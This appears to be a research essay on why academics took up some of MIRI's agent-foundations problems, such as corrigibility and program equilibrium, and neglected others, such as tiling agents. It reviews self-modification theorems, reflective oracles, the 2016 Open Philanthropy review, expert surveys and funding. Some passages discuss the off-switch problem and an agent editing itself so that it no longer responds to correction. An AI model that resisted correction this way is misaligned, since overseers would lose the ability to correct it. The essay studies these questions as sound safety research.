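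Because of two assumptions, the theorem doesn't address MIRI's harder questions. The first is that the agent's observations can't depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes Newcomb's predictor, so the theorem covers stable goals but not stable decision rules. The second is that the agent knows what each modification would make it do, so it never has to trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee.

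### When the agent makes small mistakes

The realistic agent is also a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model and dropped this assumption. Their *ε-optimizer* chooses actions whose expected total value is within ε of the best available. They prove that after *t* − 1 steps in which it could modify itself, its expected loss from then on can be as high as:

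min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could earn. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that maximum is 10, and the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66.

The growth comes from discounting. Discounted to the first step, a total loss 66 steps later is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then turns itself into something useless therefore stays within its permitted error. If it couldn't modify itself, and remained an ε-optimizer in every situation, its loss would never exceed 0.01. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly, and with γ = 0.99 a total loss takes 917 steps.

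Tětek and colleagues find no such growth for agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information. With γ = 0.9 again, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2 of the possible 10. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The loss also has a fixed bound if the agent discounts too steeply. These agents do as well as possible by their own slightly mistaken standard, so they never choose a successor that does worse by that standard.

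The exponential decline is a worst case, and an ε-optimizer may not decline at all. By its own discounted measure it never loses more than ε, so the decline matters only to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues expect designers to care more, because designers may add discounting only to make planning easier. The model also leaves out any human who could correct the agent.

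### Oracles that answer at random

All these results assume that an agent can make predictions about itself, which is difficult for a Bayesian agent. Such an agent spreads its belief over a class of hypotheses but, like Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, is usually too complex to belong to that class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why extra computing power doesn't help. If the hypotheses can consult a more powerful deterministic oracle, the best predictor for the larger class needs something even more powerful.

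*Reflective oracles*, which MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor introduced with Paul Christiano in 2015, remove this gap. Given a program, an input and a threshold *p*, the oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, and 0 if the probability is below *p*. The program may consult the same oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the danger with a program that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs whichever the oracle calls less likely. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability *r*, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*:

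- If *r* is below 1/2, the program usually outputs 1. The oracle must then always answer 1, so *r* would have to be 1.
- If *r* is above 1/2, the program usually outputs 0, and *r* would have to be 0.
- If *r* is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 half the time. Its probability equals the threshold, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The oracle also has some freedom when a program might never halt. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle is consistent for all programs at once. Leike and colleagues also showed that one such oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

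### The grain of truth

Leike and colleagues applied these oracles to a problem from economics. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each plays a best response to its beliefs and assigns positive probability, a *grain of truth*, to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a rich class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

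Small classes of strategies that contain the best responses to beliefs about the class are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who is unsure which of these strategies the opponent is using has a best response in the same class. This is no longer true if tit for tat is added. Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to define a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class.

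Even then, Bayesian players may fail to learn an unfamiliar game, because they avoid experiments that could do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues therefore turned to *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, then draws again. Players who do this converge to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

UAI, a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty, published the paper in 2016, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also presented the result as a solution to the grain of truth problem. Little work on the subject followed for several years. In 2025, Leike and Taylor returned to it with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They conceded that the original paper had neither fully stated nor proved a solution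 to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game, and they supplied the proof.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain why their result doesn't contradict earlier impossibility theorems. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young had pointed out that tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost always break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable class excludes such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the equilibrium depend on a very fragile idealization.

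Every player also has to consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate people. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that models both itself and its surroundings. One such agent is Self-AIXI, a 2023 proposal that replaces planning with predictions of the agent's own future actions. Its inventors assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but they did not construct such a class, and reflective oracles provide one.

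*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to groups of agents. Most of its authors work at Google, and Hutter is among them. The paper's agent holds beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes its own behaviour, so its choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as evidential decision theory recommends. The agent also expects some similarity between agents from the start, because it gives more probability to universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

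Kusum, whom Wyeth co-mentored, applies reflective oracles to pure prediction. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A predictor with a reflective oracle learns this rule because its class of hypotheses includes the predictor itself, and therefore also a hybrid that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. If describing the hybrid takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times in the infinite sequence.

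### Demski's programme on trust

Reflective oracles let a Bayesian agent represent itself, but Abram Demski doesn't think they solve the problem of trust. An agent with such an oracle can foresee the output of any computation, including its successor's, so it can easily trust the successor because it knows everything the successor will do. Demski wants conditions for trust that don't require this foresight.

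The basic argument that an updateless agent is stable assumes that the agent ranks complete policies by their expected utility under its original beliefs, and that a rewrite affects the outcome only by changing which policy the agent follows. No rewrite can then do better than the best policy, so an agent that already follows that policy gains nothing by rewriting itself. The argument also requires that the agent be able to find the best policy.

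*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that have known effects and always work. Real agents can't separate self-modifications from other actions so clearly, since a robot that walks past a strong magnet may accidentally change its own program. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), therefore lets the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its computation. He calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

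An agent with limited computing power can't work out the best policy, and it may want a successor precisely because the successor would find better policies. Demski hopes to handle this case with logical induction, for which a limited tiling result already exists. He sees the clearest open problems in this area, but doubts that solving them would by itself tell people when to trust an AI system. *Abram Demski*, his profile at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, presents an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case to study first. Another project he offered through MATS represents human science and philosophy with one logical inductor and progress in AI with a second, and is meant to study when one should trust the other.

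### Testing instead of proof

Engineers have meanwhile built systems that modify themselves without any theory of trust. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the proof with testing, and keeps a change to its code only if the modified system does well enough on benchmarks.

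*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that an agent can pass its tests and still ruin its ability to learn. In the paper's example, a program classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility on the data at hand. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 points. With ten examples, degree 9 therefore gives a perfect fit even if the labels are random, so the fit is no evidence that the program will classify new points correctly.

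Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a set of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its general guarantee of learning from finite data if and only if the set of all models it could reach through its own edits has bounded capacity. Their safeguard allows an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

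In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can lose the ability to learn even if it makes each edit to itself only after proving that the edit immediately increases utility. The theorem's guarantee assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source, but an agent that acts in the world changes what it sees next. The theorem therefore fits automated model selection better than it fits an agent choosing a successor. It also doesn't address whether the agent keeps its goal.

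*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human oversight. Human feedback, written principles and adversarial testing all give an agent signals it has to learn from. If an agent edited itself so that it could no longer learn from a limited amount of feedback, it would stop responding to correction, even if it had never had a reason to resist.

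## Tractability and publishability as explanations

The best direct evidence on why academics ignored some of these problems comes from a grant decision. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked computer scientists to judge the quality of a sample of MIRI's recent work.

### The 2016 review

MIRI sent in five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was the HOL paper, on reflection in a theorem prover. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read them, as did seven outside computer science professors and one outside graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and talking to MIRI's staff. The advisers and programme staff then spent a day comparing impressions.

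Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The HOL paper was the clear exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

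Most of the advisers didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

The review is limited as evidence about the field. No outside reviewer saw logical induction, the result MIRI was proudest of, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey assessed it, from a presentation. Open Philanthropy had also asked for work by newer staff, to see what another hire might add, and wanted to avoid papers Christiano had co-written. The FairBot paper was too old, and Christiano was a co-author. Soares also proposed the paper on the grain of truth problem, which he thought more likely than any of the others to be well received, but it wasn't among the five.

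The sample included no work on corrigibility, decision theory or games. The verdict therefore applies to only two of the seven problems, bounded rationality and tiling agents, and to only a small part of the work on each.

### What the reviewers objected to

Two of the papers were steps towards logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* was about keeping probabilities consistent with known logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was about learning from observed patterns, such as how often each digit occurs in π, when the right answers may arrive very late.

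One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* called MIRI's researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". This reviewer found the particular problems unexciting but was enthusiastic about the general area, and admitted to not having read MIRI's other papers carefully. The other reviewer wanted "concrete natural examples" in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't.

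Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave an example. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. Applying Solomonoff's method to logical sentences in the obvious way treats these axioms as independent, so the probability that all of them are true is zero, just as a fair coin has no chance of landing heads forever. A reasoner then can't work out what follows if they are all true.

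A reviewer of the paper on delayed answers complained about "unclear notation and definitions" and thought an existing framework for delayed feedback would have been enough. The reviewer also suggested a standard method that averages competing forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. Soares conceded that the notation was stranger than it had to be, because MIRI's researchers were not "natives to this subfield". But he defended the new framework because the paper contains an example designed to make the standard method fail. In this example, a single toss of a fair coin settles a whole run of predictions. If it lands heads, the standard method assigns heads a probability close to 1 by the end of the run, even though the coin is fair.

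So some of the unfamiliarity came from bad presentation and some from the problem itself. A reader who knew the subfield would have had trouble telling which was which.

One of the advisers used double Q-learning to illustrate what good research in this area would look like. Q-learning, a popular way to train an agent, has the agent estimate how much reward it can expect in each situation, and these estimates are systematically too high. Researchers devised double Q-learning as a correction, applied it to deep-learning systems and got better performance, which anyone in the field can recognize as progress. Soares accepted that such work was worthwhile but thought existing machine-learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI would add little by joining them.

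He gave a similar reason for MIRI's choice of problems. MIRI expected to have more effect on questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, because some deep problems might be fairly easy for somebody willing to use unusual tools. He called such results "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He wrote that part of the case for a research non-profit was that these problems are "often an awkward fit for academia".

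If so, academics neglected these problems partly because of how MIRI picked them, as the 2014 agenda's preference for uncrowded topics also suggests. This can explain why few academics worked on the listed problems at first, but not why universities later took up corrigibility and not tiling agents, since MIRI chose both for the same agenda.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares published with his comments. He expected the safety techniques that eventually work to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, which most reviewers would think they could have invented. If one of MIRI's solutions involved a hard proof, he took it as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. A reviewer who applied this standard would struggle to tell a simple insight from a trivial remark, because the two can look the same. But Yudkowsky also expected future graduate students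 to be won over by simple ideas such as utility indifference, and corrigibility did become the problem that academics took most directly from MIRI's list.

### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated how the outside reviewers would receive each paper.

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Critical, with one reviewer faulting the proofs |
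| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| The HOL paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | One outside reviewer, who was impressed |

He got the general tone right. He expected *Inductive Coherence* to get reviews like those MIRI had already received from the conference IJCAI: the paper is well written and the mathematics correct, but it's unclear whether the result was hard to get or what it is for. He also predicted that reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would complain that it ignored obvious simplifications.

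Soares wrongly expected that most reviewers wouldn't understand the HOL paper. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found several gaps in the argument for its main theorem. The reviewer thought the gaps could probably be fixed, but that the result could not be relied on until they were. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications.

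MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers without time for much more discussion would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the lukewarm verdict reveals little about MIRI's progress. The HOL paper is some evidence against the warning. By Soares's account, the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, but its reviewer was impressed. An outsider could evidently recognize good work from MIRI in the outsider's own field, although one reviewer is very little to go on.

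### Dewey's argument from lack of interest

In 2017 Dewey argued that the lack of academic interest was itself evidence about the work's merit. He was discussing highly reliable agent design, the part of the agenda that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection. His argument had four parts:

1. If this were good basic science of AI, a reasonable number of AI researchers would recognize it, even if its style was unfamiliar. They would be more interested still if it applied to systems like today's.
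2. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it.
3. MIRI's position outside academia and its way of writing explain part of this but not all. The 2016 reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, and some praised the HOL paper, which people put off by MIRI's manner would be unlikely to do. Researchers had also taken up corrigibility and value learning, which MIRI had promoted too.
4. The lack of interest is therefore evidence that the work is less promising.

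Dewey estimated about a 10 per cent chance that a mature version of the work would significantly help people build aligned AI, taking into account what other research might achieve. He called his views provisional and expected some of them to be mistaken.

The argument depends heavily on the comparison with corrigibility because that comparison holds the authors constant. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers dismissive of the alignment problem and others afraid of being associated with MIRI. But if that were the main obstacle, it should have kept researchers away from corrigibility as well.

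However, the comparison is between different kinds of problems. Researchers at Berkeley could model the off switch as a small game and prove a theorem about it. Nobody has found an equally simple version of the tiling problem that ordinary AI researchers can work on. Academics may have chosen corrigibility because they could write papers about it, not because they thought the other problems lacked merit.

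Dewey also gave a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major step forward for philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had evaluated it seriously had told him so. Yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected for work of that quality, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication.

Dewey didn't excuse computer scientists' lack of interest in the same way, because he knew of no comparable group who had examined the rest of the work closely and been convinced by it. Open Philanthropy's advisers had examined it, and their unfavourable view was probably his biggest single piece of evidence on this point. The distinction is fair, but it rests on the judgment of very few people. Open Philanthropy found it difficult to identify anyone clearly qualified to assess the work, and it noted that Christiano,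 who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research. Dewey's philosophy example also weakens the argument from lack of interest, because the experts he had talked to in that field admired the work and he didn't take its neglect there as a sign of poor quality.

### Four explanations compared

"Tractability" and "publishability" cover several possible reasons for neglect, and they predict different things:

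- *Difficulty*: academics stay away because they can't solve the problem.
- *No foothold*: there is no earlier literature to build on, no obvious venue for a paper, and no agreed measure of progress.
- *Irrelevance*: the problem seems to have nothing to do with deep learning.
- *Presentation*: its authors explained it badly to outsiders.

In the table, "yes" means the obstacle was present, so the explanation predicts neglect. A good explanation would have "no" in the rows for problems with strong uptake and "yes" in the last three rows.

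| Problem | Academic uptake | Difficulty | No foothold | Irrelevance | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between programs | Strong | No: the main theorems came early | No: folk theorems since 2004 | Partly: proofs about neural networks may be impossible | No: FairBot repaired a known weakness |
| Incentives and the off switch | Strong, in altered form | Yes: no accepted solution to the whole 2015 list | Partly: little literature, but games and causal graphs suited it | No | No |
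| Imperfect recall | Strong, and older than MIRI | Yes: NP-hard even with one player | No: game theorists defined it in 1953 | Partly: its main use was poker | No: academics posed it |
| Bounded rationality | Strong in general, slight for MIRI's version | Partly: guarantees hold only in the long run | Partly: TARK accepted papers, but results give no finite yardstick | Yes | Yes: reviewers disliked the notation and lack of examples |
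| Tiling agents | Slight | Partly: solutions exist but have defects | Mostly: theorem proving offered a way in to one part | Yes: it concerns agents that act on proofs | Partly: the HOL paper was clear but left out the AI motivation |
| Logical counterfactuals | Slight | Yes: nobody has an accepted definition | Yes in computer science, no in philosophy | Mostly | Partly: on Dewey's account, communication held it back in philosophy |
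| Reflective stability | Slight | Partly: theorems cover idealized agents | Partly: UAI published the oracle work | Partly: self-modifying systems now exist | No |

Difficulty is the weakest explanation, since two of the three problems with strong uptake were difficult. A lack of agreed standards for a solution seems to deter academics much more than a lack of fast algorithms. Finding the best plan for a forgetful player is NP-hard, yet game theorists have written about such players for decades, and a proof that the task is NP-hard was itself publishable. They can prove this because they agree on what counts as the best plan. Nobody can say exactly what a correct theory of logical counterfactuals would have to deliver, so a researcher can't even prove that the problem is hard.

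Irrelevance to deep learning could explain why machine-learning researchers ignored tiling agents. But much of the work on program equilibrium and imperfect recall comes from game theorists, who didn't need a connection to neural networks to find these problems interesting.

Poor presentation was not an obstacle for any of the three problems with strong uptake, which supports it as an explanation, but it was at most a partial obstacle for the three with slight uptake. Soares and Benja Fallenstein also helped write both the agenda and the 2015 paper on corrigibility, so the same people introduced academics to problems that caught on and problems that didn't. Poor presentation may still have delayed interest in logical uncertainty, since the reviewers' complaints about it were specific and Soares accepted several of them.

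The explanation that academics ignored problems without a foothold fits best, but it is nearly circular for program equilibrium and imperfect recall, which count as shared or older problems because academics were already working on them. Corrigibility is a better test. It had almost no technical literature in 2015, but the Berkeley group soon solved a much simplified version with standard game theory. Academics seem to adopt a problem when existing tools can produce a result about some recognizable piece of it.

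Tractability and publishability explain the case of reflective stability less well. Reinforcement learning and game theory both offered tools, and a leading conference published one of the main results, but little followed for several years. The table covers only seven problems, and the person who rated them already knew the outcomes, so it is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming one.

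### Published, praised and hardly followed

Unlike other work on tiling, the HOL paper used established software, appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and offered working code to improve and an obvious next step, but few people took up the work.

One reason is that few people, including few safety researchers, had the skills to continue the work. Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background to review the paper, and found only one outsider. The paper also gave people who had the skills little reason to build on it. One of the advisers noticed that, apart from a few brief allusions, it didn't discuss any connection to safety research. An expert in theorem provers could therefore admire the construction without seeing why anyone should want a program that approves its own replacement.

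Soares described a related obstacle when he explained why MIRI studied self-reference. He compared its method to pulling on loose threads in current theories of reasoning to see where they lead. MIRI chose the threads largely by mathematical intuition, and he found the reasoning behind such intuitions "really difficult" to pass on. He hoped that outsiders could judge the intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to. Until then, an academic who read one of the papers could check the proof but could not independently work out which paper should come next. A problem can therefore yield one publishable paper without being easy to adopt, because adoption requires a second group that knows how to continue the work.

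### What experts preferred in 2025

More recent evidence comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people and got usable answers from 53, about 10 per cent. Roughly half of those who described their background were academics. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions:

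- *Importance*: would solving the area's main problems significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage?
- *Tractability*: would an extra $10 million over two years bring significant, measurable progress?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of at most 25, and ranked the 76 areas for which they had at least three ratings on each question. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked last.

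Imperfect recall, tiling and logical counterfactuals had no separate entries, but some areas are close to problems on MIRI's list or to related academic work.

| Area in the survey | Nearest problem | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | Experiments on cooperation | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | Cooperation between programs | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |
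| Decision theory and rational agency | Logical counterfactuals | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | Tiling agents, reflective stability, bounded rationality | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Causal incentives | Incentives and the off switch | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 71 |

The areas match the problems only loosely. The area ranked 11th covers far more than program equilibrium, although one of the survey's three examples of work in it is a paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on games between programs that can read each other's code. The area's score mostly reflects concern about groups of language-model agents, so it shouldn't be taken as support for theorems about FairBot.

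The low score for causal incentives is more surprising, because university groups have published on it steadily. Respondents rated it below embedded agency on both questions, but the gap may not be real, since only 10 or 11 people rated each area and they disagreed widely about causal incentives. Their tractability ratings for causal incentives had a variance of 2.32, so the standard error of the average is nearly half a point, and the two areas' average tractability ratings differ by only 0.19.

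There is no sign that academics adopted causal incentives research because experts thought it more tractable. The survey also defines tractability by whether an extra $10 million would reduce the risk of a disaster within two years, which differs from what attracts university researchers to a problem. A doctoral student can prove a good theorem about an influence diagram without that money or any such reduction in risk. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their questions put slow, long-term research at a disadvantage.

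All six areas in the survey's category for theoretical foundations and provable safety ranked 45th or lower, even though the raters had picked that category as one they knew. This supports the view that specialists who care about near-term harm give theory a low priority. It doesn't explain why universities adopted some theoretical problems and ignored others, because respondents gave low scores to both kinds.

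## Funding as an explanation

Academics may have chosen problems because donors funded them, though donors have supported work on both the adopted and the ignored problems. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four grants between 2016 and 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, began in 2021 with a commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. In 2026 CAIF opened another fund with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, and ARIA, a British agency that funds research and development.

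| Date | From | To | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 | One year, with renewal likely |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million | Three years, general support |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million | Two years, general support |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.70 million | Two years, general support |
| 2021 | Center on Emerging Risk Research | CAIF | $15 million | Research on cooperative AI |
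| From 2021 | CAIF | FOCAL | $500,000 | Setting up the lab, to 2025 |
| From 2021 | Center on Emerging Risk Research | FOCAL | $3 million | Supporting Conitzer's work there |
| 2026 | CAIF and partners | Applicants worldwide | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million each, for the safety of interacting AI agents |

The four grants to MIRI add up to $14.6 million, almost as much as CAIF started with. The size of the donations therefore can't explain why academics preferred cooperation to tiling. However, most of MIRI's money arrived after it had made other research its priority.

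### What MIRI did with the money

MIRI spent about $2 million in 2016 and had slightly more than that in reserve. Soares, then its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but it had strong reservations after its technical review. It thought any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose $500,000 to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it.

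Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with the papers it had reviewed. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and it wanted to compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. It also thought MIRI would attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it could support. The grant was close in size to what it expected to offer strong academic applicants.

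Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in October 2017, before the fuller reassessment it had planned to make after two years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement.

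Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI was for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships. In 2020 MIRI received its largest grant ever, also from Open Philanthropy. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it provided $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget. This was more than the whole budget Soares had wanted in 2016.

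Agent foundations didn't grow in proportion. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused mainly on a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, which Soares declared largely a failure in December 2020. Over the next two years, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the agent foundations team stayed the same size and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

MIRI's preference for secrecy probably also limited what academics could take up. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that his time there had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He thought secrecy slowed research considerably because it removed the feedback that public work gets. LessWrong's list of posts on tiling agents, *Tiling Agents*, has only one entry between August 2018 and August 2024, though it may be incomplete. Academics couldn't build on results that MIRI hadn't published, however well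 donors had funded the work.

### The end of the team

In its 2024 update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders doubted that technical work would succeed in time unless governments first slowed AI development. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's main advantage in the longer term, and wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation.

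MIRI then closed the agent foundations team. It had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal sponsorship, with separate funds, but decided to part ways. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, an employee explained that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee thought the field did more good than harm.

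A shortage of money can't have forced this decision. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had typically held during past fundraisers, and dropped the formal fundraiser it had planned for that year.

Agent foundations researchers had trouble finding money. Demski budgeted $144,000 for a year's work on tiling. This covered $19,200 for health insurance and pay of $60 an hour, which was 60 per cent of what he thought he could earn elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advanced him $10,000 and then turned down his full application. Supporters on Patreon, a site for small regular donations, gave about $2,000 a month. A private donor eventually promised about $100,000, but working out how to transfer it took roughly six months.

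Some supporters had hoped that a separate organization would raise money more easily, because donors who disliked MIRI's politics could still support the research. One such organization, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively small amounts. However, Demski, whom MATS now lists as a research scientist at AFFINE, reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026) that by January 2026 he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for money for 2027.

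The $3.5 million for FOCAL would have covered Demski's budget for 24 years. Lack of money therefore limited work on tiling after 2024, but by then academics had gone more than ten years without adopting the problem.

### Who pays for cooperative AI

CAIF's original donor, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, described itself in 2021 as a non-profit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. On its website, CAIF now credits the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, apparently the same donor under a new name. CAIF's own account of its work, unlike the donor's 2021 statement, explains why such a donor would care about conflict between AI systems in particular.

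The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) argues that making each AI system safe on its own isn't enough when different people own the systems. Two agents may each serve their owners faithfully and still end up in a conflict that harms both. Making agents more capable doesn't necessarily prevent this. An agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat, and an agent that understands others well can deceive them more easily. CAIF therefore aims to fund *differential progress*, meaning progress on skills that help agents cooperate more than they help agents threaten or manipulate one another.

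This concern with promises and threats leads naturally to program equilibrium. Jesse Clifton, who works on grants at Macroscopic and is a trustee of CAIF, co-wrote the 2023 paper on commitment games, so at least one person involved in the funding had already published on the problem.

CAIF also has much closer ties to established AI research than MIRI had. Its trustees include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Thore Graepel, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Conitzer, who heads the lab that received CAIF's first major grant, is one of its advisers. In 2021, CAIF listed Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy during the 2016 review, as a prospective trustee.

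### What current funders would accept

CAIF judges proposals by their importance, their tractability and how likely the work is to happen without its funding. Tiling would do well on the last criterion, since Demski knows of hardly anyone else working on it. But CAIF defines importance as contributing to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, and a theory about an agent and its own successor doesn't obviously do that.

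The Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve grants in December 2024, worth a little over $3 million. All of them went to university researchers, and none was for tiling or logical counterfactuals. A $500,000 project at Stanford uses ordinary rather than logical counterfactuals to study how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another. Most of the other grants support work on learning agents or language models, so even theorists of cooperation receive only part of the foundation's money.

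CAIF announced the new fund in June 2026 in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. It invited proposals in four areas:

- realistic environments for testing groups of agents
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- protocols for identity, reputation and commitment
- methods for monitoring and controlling deployed groups of agents

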